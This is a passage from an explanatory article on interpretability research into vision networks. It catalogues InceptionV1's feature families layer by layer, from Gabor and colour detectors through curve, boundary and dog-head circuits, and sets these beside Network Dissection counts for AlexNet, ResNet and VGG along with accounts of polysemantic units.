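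Many families consist of near copies of one detector. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance. Their first example is a set of ten units that detect the same curve at ten different angles. If the curve in the image turns, one unit's response fades and the next unit's response grows. Let $f(x)$ be the list of the ten responses at some position in image $x$, and let $g$ be a rotation by one step. Then, approximately:

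$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

$g$ rotates the image around that position on the left-hand side and moves each number in the list by one place on the right-hand side. Copies can also differ in hue or be mirror images of each other. Copies that differ in size are usually in different layers.

The range of angles a family has to cover depends on the pattern it detects. A curve looks the same only after a full turn, but a straight line looks the same after half a turn and a square crosshatch after a quarter. A family of line detectors therefore only has to cover 180 degrees.

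### Edges and colours in conv2d0 and conv2d1

In every vision model the team had examined, the first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter responds to an edge or fine stripes at one angle. Its weights form a few parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative, which fade towards the sides. A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side of its patch and roughly the opposite hue on the other, such as blue beside yellow. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the taxonomy, these two families make up 85 per cent of conv2d0, or about 54 of its 64 units.

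Colour-contrast detectors vary in hue and angle, and the two interact. Rotating a patch of blue beside yellow by 180 degrees swaps the two colours, and so does moving each hue halfway round the colour wheel.

InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of other networks, and many only roughly match the standard patterns. The team suspected that little of the training signal had reached the first layers. InceptionV1 is older than batch normalization, a method that rescales a layer's values during training and makes deep networks easier to train. A later version that uses batch normalization has cleaner filters, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

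The filters in conv2d1 are 1 by 1, so each unit has a single weight for each of the 64 units before it. A unit can add up the responses of different units at the same position, but it can't arrange edges into a new shape. The clearest result of this adding is the complex Gabor family, whose units respond to an edge at one angle regardless of which side is dark.

They can do this because the Gabor filters in conv2d0 nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights. If one member of a pair responds to an edge with its dark side on the left, the other responds to an edge with its dark side on the right. A complex Gabor has positive weights for both. Let $s$ be the weighted sum that one filter computes before it replaces negative values with zero. Its partner computes $-s$. If the constants are zero and both filters have a weight of 1, the complex unit's response is:

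$$\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)=|s|$$

An edge with $s=3$ and the reversed edge with $s=-3$ therefore both give a response of 3.

Complex Gabors are also less sensitive to the exact position of an edge. As an edge moves across a striped Gabor filter, the filter's sum rises, falls and changes sign, so a single filter misses the edge at some positions. Its partner responds at many of those. The pooling step between the two layers adds more tolerance. Complex Gabors also combine filters at slightly different angles, so a small rotation makes little difference.

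The family is named after "complex cells" in the visual cortex, which neuroscientists had long known to behave like this. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call this way of combining units "unioning over cases" and describe the same arrangement much later in the network, where units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a unit that responds to both.

Other conv2d1 units detect colour contrast with more tolerance than those in conv2d0. Some resemble Gabor filters but respond to a wider range of angles, and others respond to lower frequencies, or broader and more gradual changes in the image.

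### Lines and tiny shapes in conv2d2

The filters in conv2d2 are 3 by 3, so its units can combine edges at neighbouring positions. About a quarter of the layer (roughly 48 of 192 units) responds to lines. Line detectors respond best to one longer line, unlike Gabor filters, which respond best to a short patch of stripes. The layer also has detectors for tiny curves, corners and diverging lines, and a single detector for a very small circle. In the optimized pictures, the tiny curves consist of short straight pieces. All these units respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape. For example, a line detector responds somewhat to a small curve that runs alongside the line.

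The circle and diverging-line units both combine edges around a centre. Olah and colleagues show in their equivariance article that the circle unit has positive weights for edges at right angles to a line from the centre, while the diverging-line unit has positive weights for edges parallel to that line. Directly above the centre, for example, a horizontal edge excites the circle unit and a vertical edge excites the diverging-line unit.

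Colour contrast units also appear in this layer, along with a new family, colour centre-surround, which responds to one hue in the middle of the patch and the opposite hue around it. Such a unit can combine contrast detectors at several angles. To detect green surrounded by purple, it needs purple-to-green contrast on the left, green-to-purple contrast on the right, and the corresponding changes above and below. Although each input detects contrast at a particular angle, the combined unit responds the same way when the image is rotated. Centre-surround units with different hues still appear in the seventh or eighth layer.

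Colour also helps to detect lines. A line detector responds more strongly when the two sides of the line differ in colour, and less strongly when the colour changes along the line. This holds for all hues, so the response does not show which colours were present.

### What "texture" covers

A texture unit responds to a small pattern that repeats over an area, while a shape unit responds only when particular parts are in particular places. In conv2d2 the textures include Gabor-like stripes, hatching, fine high-frequency detail and coarse low-frequency variation. Some of these have little in common except the lack of a definite shape.

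A few conv2d2 units respond to different textures on the two sides of their patch. Mixed3a has a clear family of such units, the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) count 15 of them in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, about 6 per cent of the layer's 256 units. All 15 are most strongly connected to the same two groups of conv2d2 units, one for high frequencies and one for low. The detectors differ mainly in where the weights for each group are positive, which determines their orientation.

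The 2017 appendix to *Feature Visualization* described these layers in much less detail. It called the mixed3a units interesting textures and the mixed3b units more complex but still very local ones. The channel objective probably encouraged that description, because it renders even a detector for one small curve as a sheet of curves that looks like a texture. The weights provided another way to distinguish texture units from shape units, and the taxonomy found dozens of shape units in these layers.

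### Greys, circles and triangles in mixed3a

Before mixed3a, colour detectors mostly compare a hue with its opposite. From this layer on, many compare colour with the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights in the circuit for a black-and-white detector are negative and connect it to colour-detecting units. The team summarized its computation as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

Ignoring positions and the smaller weights, the response is:

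$$h=\max\Big(0,\;b-\sum_{c}|w_c|\,g_c\Big)$$

Here $g_c$ is the response of colour unit $c$, and $b$ is the constant, which must be positive for this simplified version to work. The output is $b$ when no colour unit responds, and each colour unit that responds lowers it. With $b=1$ and every $|w_c|$ equal to 2, a single colour response of 0.5 brings the output to zero. The simplified version would respond as strongly to a blank grey wall as to a black-and-white photograph, though the real unit has other weights that might distinguish the two.

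Detecting missing colour can help classify an image, because black-and-white photographs may be more common under some ImageNet labels than others. The team points to a unit that responds to black-and-white portraits. Other units in the family respond to colour on one side and black and white on the other. The network later combines these into units that detect a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse, much as it combines colour-contrast detectors into centre-surround units.

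Small circles and eyes are another family in mixed3a. These units get most of their input from the tiny curves and the early circle detector in conv2d2. Curves that bend around the centre are evidence for a circle, while curves that face away from it at each position form what the team calls an evolute, a term from geometry. Larger versions appear in later layers, with a medium evolute in mixed3b and large circles and evolutes in mixed4a.

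Triangle detectors combine ordinary line detectors with detectors for lines that lie to one side of the patch. The name fits their pictures, but later layers seem to make little use of them for detecting triangles. Those layers mostly use these units to detect several edges at once or, together with many other units, to detect the outline of something convex. "Multi-edge detector" would often be a better name if it were based on how later layers use the unit.

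### From fur precursors to parted fur

Detecting fur involves at least two families of neurons. Fur precursors in mixed3a respond to fur-like texture, and mixed3b combines them into oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like hair on a person's head.

An oriented fur detector could combine two precursors, one that responds to tufts leaning left and one that responds to tufts leaning right. It could have positive weights for the first on one half of its patch and for the second on the other half. It would then respond most strongly where the two directions of fur meet along a line. Fur that leans the same way across the whole patch would supply only about half as much input. Rotating the arrangement gives a detector for a line at another angle.

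Oriented fur detectors differ from general texture detectors in their dependence on layout. A fine-texture unit can respond to grass, gravel or wool as long as the detail has the right scale, and rearranging the patch need not change its response much. The oriented fur detector responds only when particular kinds of fur appear on particular sides. This presumably gives later layers some information about an animal's body, since fur often changes direction along the back or around the face. The team suspected that the circuit is specific to ImageNet, which contains many dogs.

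Fur units are hard to label from photographs alone. Olah and colleagues point out in *Zoom In* that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could respond to many of the same images. The circuit supports the fur-texture description, because the layer that feeds these units has no detectors for legs or whole bodies.

### Boundaries between objects

Boundary detectors in mixed3b can look like larger edge or curve detectors in their pictures, but their weights show that they combine edges with other cues. Changes in brightness alone don't reliably show where an object ends, because shadows also have edges and some objects are as bright as their background.

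The unit mixed3b:345 responds to vertical boundaries. Schubert and colleagues found that it has positive weights for edges, colour contrasts, line ends and high-low frequency detectors. A line that stops suddenly can mean that another object covers the rest of it. A change from fine detail to smoothness often occurs where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background.

The following simplified scenes show why several cues are better than one:

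| Scene | Brightness edge | Colour change | Fine texture beside smoothness | Object boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow across a lawn | Yes | No | No | No |
| A red apple against equally bright green leaves | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A grey bird in front of a blurred grey wall | Weak | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brushed metal beside the screen of a music player | Weak | No | Yes | No |

No other column matches the last one in every row. Adding the cues helps with the first three scenes, but the last two have the same cues and different answers. The music player comes from Schubert and colleagues' photographs, where a high-low frequency detector responds to the contrast between the player's metal and its screen, and also to the text of a watermark.

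The direction of a frequency change hardly matters for detecting a boundary. The unit mixed3b:345 responds strongly to a change of frequency across a vertical line whether the fine detail is on the left or the right. It has positive weights for both kinds of high-low frequency detector, just as a complex Gabor has positive weights for edges with opposite contrast. These weights form a vertical stripe, so the detected frequency changes have to line up vertically.

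High-low frequency detectors also contribute through negative weights. The unit mixed3b:314 responds to a double boundary, and some of these detectors lower its response when the texture changes where the object should continue without a break.

Schubert and colleagues used boundary detectors to explain why high-low frequency detectors exist, since training tends to create features only if later layers can use them. They ranked the mixed3b units by the total strength of their weights from high-low frequency detectors, and eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. Boundary detection is the main use of high-low frequency detectors, but they also contribute to a detector for an hourglass shape and to one for a texture surrounded by a different texture.

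### Curves, eyes and small heads

The other large group in mixed3b consists of curve-related units. Besides curve detectors, it includes units for circles, spirals, S-shapes, evolutes and divots (sharp curves that stick out). *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) counts 30 curve-related units, or about 6 per cent of the layer, including "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different angles.

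In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues use a narrower definition of the curve family, which excludes units for straight lines, sharp corners and spirals, even though spiral units depend on curves. The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. A full circle of that size would be 120 pixels across, but their receptive field is only 91 pixels wide, so they can respond only to an arc. They get much of their input from smaller curve detectors in mixed3a, with positive weights for small curves at a similar angle along the arc and negative weights for curves that bend the opposite way. The team later tested this family in much more detail than most others.

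Some mixed3b units respond to eyes, and others respond crudely to heads small enough to fit within the layer's 91-pixel receptive field. The layer still has many simple units, such as colour centre-surround detectors. The taxonomy describes mixed3b as straddling two levels of abstraction and lists over a dozen families in the layer.

The team compared its mixed3b names with automatic labels from Network Dissection. The program often weakly matched whole objects to units that looked to the team like curve, divot or boundary detectors. Its best match for mixed3b:372 was "cat", but the unit appears to respond to whiskers that point left. The match is understandable because cats have whiskers, but a layer this early is unlikely to detect whole cats, and the label omits the direction of the whiskers.

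### Which families are real?

Many mixed3b units did not fit neatly into any family. Some seemed to be partway towards detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things. The team found these units frustrating because they were too complicated to describe as edges or textures but not specific enough to name after an object, and placing them in the taxonomy doesn't make them easier to describe.

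The team intended the taxonomy mainly to help researchers navigate the network and discuss it. They acknowledged that many of its families may be just convenient groupings.

Families of rotated copies are the best justified as real groups, because researchers can check whether their members have rotated versions of the same weights. High-low frequency detectors and curve detectors pass this test well. The texture family has no comparable rule, so two researchers could reasonably disagree about which neurons belong to it.

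There is also some evidence from where the units sit in the network. InceptionV1's mixed layers consist of parallel branches, and Voss and colleagues found that some families stay within one of them. All nine black-and-white versus colour units in mixed3a are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the nine units had landed in the layer at random, the chance of this would be:

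$$\binom{32}{9}\Big/\binom{256}{9}\approx 2.5\times10^{-9}$$

All 30 curve-related units in mixed3b are in that layer's 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the 480 units. The probability of this occurring by chance is below one in $10^{20}$. Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop during training could explain it. Units in a branch share a narrow set of inputs, so once those inputs are useful for one curve detector, others become easier to learn.

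The larger filters might explain part of the pattern, since a 5×5 filter suits a long curve. But Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a has curves outside its 5×5 branch and mixed3b has colour units outside its 5×5 branch, although the two layers contain fairly similar features. This is a good reason to think the branches matter as well as the filter size. The tiny probabilities assume that the researchers sorted the units without regard to their branch. Even if they did, the result supports "curve-related" only as a broad group, not the finer divisions between, say, spirals and S-shapes.

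A more independent test came in 2024. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, looked for families in mixed3b without starting from the taxonomy's labels. She used a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active directions from a large set. Gorton ran each photograph through InceptionV1 in 32 versions, which were 16 rotations of the photograph and 16 of its mirror image. The variant received the activity for the original photograph and had to predict the activity for all 32. Each learned feature therefore came with a record of how it changes as the image turns. To compare features $i$ and $j$, Gorton took the best match between their records $\mathbf f_i$ and $\mathbf f_j$ over all the rotations and reflections:

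$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\,\cos(\mathbf f_i,\;g(\mathbf f_j))$$

On a two-dimensional map based on this measure, the features formed clusters that largely matched the 2020 families. One cluster contained divots and corners, which ranged gradually from angular to curved. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found structure within families such as curves, but the families were harder to separate.

This is encouraging for the taxonomy because different families mostly stayed apart. The grouping of curves at different angles is weaker evidence, since the measure counts rotated copies as close by design. Gorton judged the separation from the map and didn't calculate how often a feature's cluster agreed with its family in the taxonomy. Olah and colleagues had already found counterparts of the curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur families in a network they forced to learn rotated copies.

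Individual units may still be poor examples of their family. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied ordinary sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. The autoencoder split conv2d1:44, which had not fit any family in the taxonomy, into several features, including brightness gradients at different angles, colour contrast and complex Gabors. A double-curve unit in mixed3b split mostly into two single-curve features, although a weaker double-curve feature remained.

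The autoencoder also split mixed3b:376, which Schubert and colleagues list among the object boundary detectors, into two features. The unit responds more to boundaries with fur on one side. One feature responds to boundaries in general and the other to fur boundaries at the same angle. Gorton presented these as early examples and did not measure how common such splits are.

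## What do units in the middle and late layers respond to?

Beyond mixed3b, many units respond to things with everyday names, such as bookshelves, snouts and traffic lights. The 2020 taxonomy stops at mixed3b, so the main guide to the later layers is the 2017 appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which captions four examples in each layer from mixed4a to mixed5a.

### From bookshelves to traffic lights

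The last column of this table lists ImageNet labels that such units could help predict. These are guesses based on the list of classes, because nobody has traced most of these units to the labels they help predict.

| Layer | Captioned examples | Labels that could use them |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | Bookshelves; dog eyes; text and rivets; birds | Bookcase, library; about 120 dog breeds; 59 kinds of bird |
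| mixed4b | Architecture; fluffy rope; trees; billiard balls | Church, palace; pool table |
| mixed4c | Palm trees; wheels; dogs on leashes; houses | Cars, trucks and bicycles; dog breeds; barn, boathouse |
| mixed4d | Dog snouts; primates; snake heads; restaurant dishes | Dog breeds; 20 kinds of primate; 17 kinds of snake; plate |
| mixed4e | Turtle shells; ice cream and bread; cat fur; sombreros | Five kinds of turtle; ice cream, French loaf; cat breeds; sombrero |
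| mixed5a | Candles; balls; brass instruments; traffic lights | Candle; soccer ball, tennis ball; trombone, cornet; traffic light |

Mixed4a follows a pooling step, and its pictures are much more complex than those of mixed3b. They begin to show parts of objects, such as a dog's eyes. In mixed4b the pictures also start to include surroundings. For example, the picture for the tree unit has sky behind the trees and ground below them.

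Mixed4c has many wheel detectors, and some of its units respond to a dog only when it is on a leash. ImageNet has no label for leashes, but it does have labels for wolves and foxes, and a leash is good evidence that an animal is a dog rather than one of these.

In mixed4d, units respond to particular kinds of snout, and in mixed4e many distinguish between species. Some units still respond to textures, but these are now the textures of ice cream, bread and cauliflower. Both layers also have units that respond to several different things, which makes a one-word caption less reliable.

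The examples become more like ImageNet's labels towards the output. ImageNet has no label for a palm tree or a house, but it does have labels for "candle" and "traffic light". However, the captioned examples cover only 24 of the 3,724 units in these six layers, and the researchers presumably picked ones that were easy to name.

### Why the pictures become readable and then stop

The improvement comes partly from larger receptive fields, which grow from 91 pixels in mixed3b to 171 in mixed4a and 299 in mixed4c. A unit that receives input from a larger patch can detect whether several parts are in the right arrangement. People also find it easier to describe what these later units respond to, since English has a word for a snout but not for most of the half-formed patterns in mixed3b.

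The picture also depends on how the program draws it. In mixed4c, the channel objective rewards a response at 196 positions, 16 pixels apart. A unit that detects houses may need a patch many times wider than that to fit a whole house, so the houses overlap. The appendix suggests looking at the neuron objective from this layer on, because it calls for only one house.

In mixed5a the pictures become harder to read, although the units often still respond to quite specific things. This may be a side effect of their tolerance to changes in viewing angle. If a unit responds to an object from many angles, the parts in its picture do not have to fit together from any one angle, so the program can raise the response by adding parts from several views. Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head unit whose picture has a geometry that is impossible for a real head but is still very informative about what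 the unit detects.

The change is more serious in mixed5b, where the units no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas. The appendix describes the layer's pictures as "mostly nonsensical collages", though a reader can sometimes identify a subject by using the diverse pictures and the dataset examples together.

The position of mixed5b in the network could explain some of this. The score for label $c$ is just a weighted sum of the units' average responses, $\bar h_k$:

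$$s_c=b_c+\sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_{c,k}\,\bar h_k$$

The network only needs the weighted sum of its units' responses to be right for each label. Suppose unit 1 responds with strength 1 to both candles and trombones, and unit 2 responds with strength 1 to candles alone. The network can use unit 2 as its candle score and unit 1 minus unit 2 as its trombone score. Both scores are correct, even though unit 1 has no sensible name. There are slightly more units than labels, so each label could have its own unit, but training does not favor that arrangement simply because it is tidier.

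This can't be the whole explanation. Earlier layers also feed into weighted sums, and ResNet-152 has the same averaging step and single linear layer at the end, yet Network Dissection matched 858 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-152's last convolutional layer to objects. The two results may not conflict, because that test is lenient and a unit can pass it while producing an unreadable picture.

Network Dissection offers one hint that the units in InceptionV1 that best match objects come before the last layer. It shows the two best-matching units for each of five objects in a version of the network trained on scenes. Eight of the ten are in mixed4e, and only the two for trains are in mixed5b. But mixed5b has a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, which makes it harder for a unit's mask to follow an object's outline. This could lower the unit's score even if it detects the object well.

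### Counting colours, textures and objects

The captions in the appendix do not show how common each kind of unit is. Network Dissection's researchers did count them, mostly in AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues sorted the units with valid hand-written names in a scene-trained AlexNet by type:

| Type of unit | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
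| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All with valid names | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |

Colour units fall from 63 per cent of the named units in the first layer to 6 per cent in the last, while object units rise from 4 to 59 per cent. The fourth layer has the most texture units, but they make up a larger share of the named units in the second layer than in any other.

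The two "object" units in conv1 may be colour units, since a first-layer filter covers only a few pixels. In the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the program matched one early unit to "sky", an object in its vocabulary, while people called the same unit "blue". Mistakes like this make object units seem to appear in earlier layers than they do.

The type of name also depends on whether a program or a person assigns it. MIT CSAIL, which developed the method, published the program's best match for every unit in conv3 of a scene-trained AlexNet. Only 101 of the 384 units score high enough to get a name. Of these, 57 are named for textures, 31 for objects, 7 for parts, 3 for scenes and 3 for colours. People named far more of the layer's units, and they used more object names than texture names.

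In at least one network, the number of kinds of object that units match peaks at a different depth from the number of kinds of part. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau et al., 2020) examines VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, trained on scenes. Units in its last convolutional layer match 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part two layers earlier. Each kind is counted once, however many units match it. The evidence for a separate peak in parts is weak because the two layers differ by only three kinds.

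The units counted here may not reliably signal their objects. *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) tested units in VGG-16 and InceptionV1 that earlier researchers had described as object detectors. When used as classifiers, the units missed many examples of their object and responded to many images without it. In these tables, "dog unit" therefore means only that dogs are the unit's best match.

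### Buildings

The captions include "architecture" in mixed4b and "houses" in mixed4c, although ImageNet has no label for "building", "house" or "skyscraper". It does have labels for many particular structures, including barn, boathouse, castle, church, greenhouse, lighthouse, monastery, mosque, palace, prison and triumphal arch. Photographs of these share walls, rows of windows, and roofs against the sky, so a general building unit would be useful for recognizing all of them. It could also help with labels such as "traffic light", whose photographs often have buildings in the background.

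*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) gave an early hint of such units. It shows selected units from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-style network trained on ImageNet and then on a smaller dataset. One unit responds to triangular structures with windows, which sounds like the gable end of a house. The smaller dataset's 20 labels include no buildings, so the network probably learned this unit from ImageNet.

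Training on scenes produces more units of this kind. A scene classifier has to tell a street from a courtyard, for example, and many such distinctions depend on buildings. *Places* (2016), which describes the large collection of scene photographs used to train these networks, compares an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with one trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, the ImageNet version had more units for the heads of dogs and people, while the scene version had more for beds, chairs and buildings.

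Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, put numbers on the difference. They counted the units in the last convolutional layer that matched an object:

| Network | Photographs | Object units | Different objects | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | Dog |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | Water |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | Dog |
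| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 | Airplane |

Units in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet detect 21 kinds of object, including skyscraper, stairway and windowpane, but not building or house, which the scene-trained AlexNet has units for. The researchers argue that training on scenes produces detectors for more kinds of object because a scene contains several objects, and detecting all of them helps the network recognize the scene. Their results for ResNet fit this only partly, because training on scenes produced detectors for more kinds of object but fewer object units in total.

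The ImageNet-trained AlexNet may have a general building unit even though none of its units is labelled "building" or "house". The program reports only the best match for each unit, and its vocabulary treats "building", "house" and "skyscraper" as separate concepts. A unit that responds to rows of windows might score highest on "skyscraper", because windows fill most of the area with that label. Alternatively, AlexNet could lack a building unit because it has less room for one. Its last convolutional layer has only 256 units, while InceptionV1 has 512 in mixed4b alone.

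In scene-trained networks, building units change with depth. In conv3 of the AlexNet on MIT CSAIL's page, three units score above the cut-off of 0.04 as skyscraper detectors, with scores from 0.05 to 0.09. The best "building" unit is just below the cut-off, and the best "house" unit reaches only 0.02. Skyscrapers are easier for a middle layer to detect because a repeating grid of windows is almost a texture. In conv5, one unit in a scene-trained AlexNet responds to castles, according to the project page by Bau and colleagues. The best house units in larger networks score 0.142 in ResNet-152, 0.137 in InceptionV1 (in mixed4e) and 0.070 in VGG-16. These scores are still modest, and in all three networks the best dog unit scores higher than the best house unit, even though the networks were trained on scenes.

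### A circuit for dogs' heads

ImageNet has so many dog breeds that a network trained on it needs to find a dog's head in any pose before it can compare the details. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe how InceptionV1 does this for heads facing left or right. Their diagram links to 14 units in four layers: two in mixed3b, four in mixed4a, six in mixed4b and two in mixed4c.

The first three layers contain two pathways, one for dogs facing left and one for dogs facing right, and each unit in one has a mirrored counterpart in the other. The pathways inhibit each other at every step, so evidence for a left-facing head lowers the response of the units for right-facing heads, and vice versa. In mixed4c the pathways join in units that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call such units multifaceted, because they respond to several different-looking cases of one idea.

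A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let $l$ and $r$ be the responses of the left and right pathways at one place in the image, and let $w$ be the strength of the inhibition. The responses in the next layer are:

$$l'=\max(0,\;l-w\,r)\qquad\qquad r'=\max(0,\;r-w\,l)$$

Suppose that the head faces left but the evidence is unclear, with $l=1$ and $r=0.8$. If $w=0.5$, one step changes the responses to 0.6 and 0.3, and a second step changes them to 0.45 and 0. The right pathway is now silent. The left response is weaker than it was, but later weights can easily scale it up.

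The unit that accepts both directions adds the two results. With $w=1$ and a single step, its response is:

$$u=\max(0,\;l-r)+\max(0,\;r-l)=|l-r|$$

The unit responds strongly if the evidence favours one direction and not at all if the evidence for both is equal. This resembles the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions is true. Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties, because its units have many other inputs. The two directions also compete locally, so the signals from two dogs facing opposite ways in different parts of a photograph do not necessarily cancel out.

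The weights also depend on position. Some units in mixed4b respond to a head with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. If a dog faces left, for instance, its head should be to the left of its neck. A right-facing head in that place is evidence against the pattern.

The final step in mixed4c is similarly selective. The unit that combines the two cases responds to left-facing heads on one side of the centre of its receptive field and to right-facing heads on the other, so the snout falls at about the same point in both cases. Its response therefore still depends on where the snout is, but no longer on which way the dog faces.

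A simpler solution would have been for the network to ignore the arrangement and respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and a snout. That would also work for both directions, but it would accept many images that contain no proper head. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the stricter method.

Their evidence is mostly the weights, supported by the optimized pictures and dataset examples. The weights are good evidence of how the units affect one another, but they don't show how much of the units' behaviour the circuit explains, because the diagram leaves out most of their connections. The team suggested testing the unit with synthetic dog heads made from a 3D model. They also planned an article that would test the circuit by editing its weights, but the Circuits series ended without it.

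### How the photographs shape the catalogue

A large share of the units in other ImageNet-trained networks also respond to dogs. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reports that 15 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet detect dogs, and that several more detect a dog's legs, body or other parts.

So many units may detect dogs because dogs are common in the photographs or because detecting them helps to separate the labels. The same paper examines the first explanation in its scene-trained network and reports only a moderate correlation (0.54) between how often an object appears in a collection of scenes and how many units detect it. It also considers whether units form for the objects that best distinguish one scene from another. The dog units in ImageNet-trained networks don't show which explanation is right, because dogs are both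 common in ImageNet and essential to about 120 of its labels.

MIT CSAIL's unit lists allow a more direct comparison. In conv3 of the AlexNet trained only on scenes, "dog" is not the best match for any of the 384 units. In conv3 of an AlexNet trained on both ImageNet and scenes, four units qualify as dog detectors. Four units qualify as skyscraper detectors, compared with three in the scene-only network, so the dog units did not replace the skyscraper units. Each network's list comes from a single training run, so small differences such as the extra skyscraper unit could be chance.

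The strongest evidence comes from retraining each network on the other's photographs. Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes. A unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which are common in scene categories such as pasture and corral. When they retrained a scene network on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, including one that had detected hair.

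Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept when the network moved from ImageNet to scenes, and 135 did when it moved the other way. The units that changed usually kept some visual resemblance to what they had detected before. The white dogs and the waterfall, for example, are both areas of white with fine, streaky detail. Of the 117 units that changed after the move to scenes, 47 still responded to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture, 18 to similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. The other eight had no clear connection to their earlier concept.

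## What do the funny and misleading units show?

Some units in the catalogues respond to odd pairs of things, such as white dogs and waterfalls. One unit in mixed4e responds to sombreros and satellite dishes, and another responds to cats and cars. Such units test whether a short name can describe a unit. The odd pairs have several causes, only some of which are a problem for a catalogue.

### One idea or several?

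The dog-head unit in mixed4c is multifaceted because "dog head" covers both the left-facing and the right-facing heads that excite it. A polysemantic unit responds to things that no single idea covers. In their glossary, Olah and colleagues count polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones, because both respond to several different-looking things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a paper about language models, treats them as alternatives. It calls a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons multifaceted, and one that responds to dice and poetry polysemantic. The paper calls this "currently a subjective definition", since nobody has worked out exactly when two things share a meaning.

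Unrelated objects can also look alike. A detector for wide, round shapes with something in the middle would respond to both sombreros and satellite dishes. It would be hard to name, because English has no short word for that shape, but it would not be polysemantic, because it would detect only one thing.

### Shared shapes and textures

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the pairing of sombreros and satellite dishes as a funny result of their visual similarity. Both are wide and round, with a crown or an antenna in the centre. ImageNet has separate labels for sombreros and radio telescopes, many of which are large dishes, so later layers need other units, such as face units, to tell them apart.

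The same layer has a unit captioned "turtle shells" that also responds to fretted instruments. A shell has lines between its plates, and a guitar's strings cross its frets, so the shared cue may be a grid of lines on a rounded object. This is a guess, since the appendix does not explain the pair.

The appendix seems to list the mixed4e unit for ice cream and bread among the layer's texture detectors, along with units for cauliflower. Cauliflower is also food, so it doesn't show whether the ice cream and bread unit detects texture or food. Foam or rough white plaster would be a better test. The spoon that excites the fur unit is more informative because it has roughly the right texture but isn't an animal.

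### Wrong labels

Sometimes the unit is reasonable and only its label is odd, as when Network Dissection matched the whisker detector mixed3b:372 to "cat".

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) examines a similar case in a ResNet trained on scenes. Network Dissection labels unit 106 in the network's last convolutional layer "bullring". Mu and Andreas extended the program to join labels with AND, OR and NOT, and to search for the combination that best overlaps with the unit's mask. With ten labels, the best description of unit 106 includes bullrings, baseball fields, tennis courts and several other sports grounds, but excludes football fields. The overlap score rises from 0.05 for "bullring" alone to 0.17. The unit apparently detects sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was just the best single label in the vocabulary.

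A longer description can still be misleading. The program described another unit as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random mixture. Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that the unit detects vertical rails. The program could not produce that description because the photographs it uses have no label for rails.

Network Dissection can also make a unit look simpler than it is, because a unit that responds equally to two unrelated things gets the name of only one of them.

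### Things that appear together

In 2015 Google researchers published optimized images for some of ImageNet's labels, and in the image for "dumbbell" the dumbbells had arms attached. Photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them, so an arm is useful evidence for the label. The image shows what raises the network's final score for "dumbbell", and because we know what that score is supposed to detect, the arms are clearly an extra. A hidden unit has no label to check against, so if one responded to dumbbells and arms, either could be the better name.

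In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found more extras of this kind in an AlexNet-style network. When they generated an image for the label "fishing reel" from a starting picture of a fish on grass, the program added more fish instead of a reel.

They wanted a separate image for each kind of photograph that excites a unit. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect photographs. For a label, these are its roughly 1,300 training photographs. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000 that the network did not train on, to which the unit responds most strongly.
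2. Record how a whole layer responds to each photograph, and use these responses to place the photographs on a flat map with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into ten groups.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group into one blurry image.
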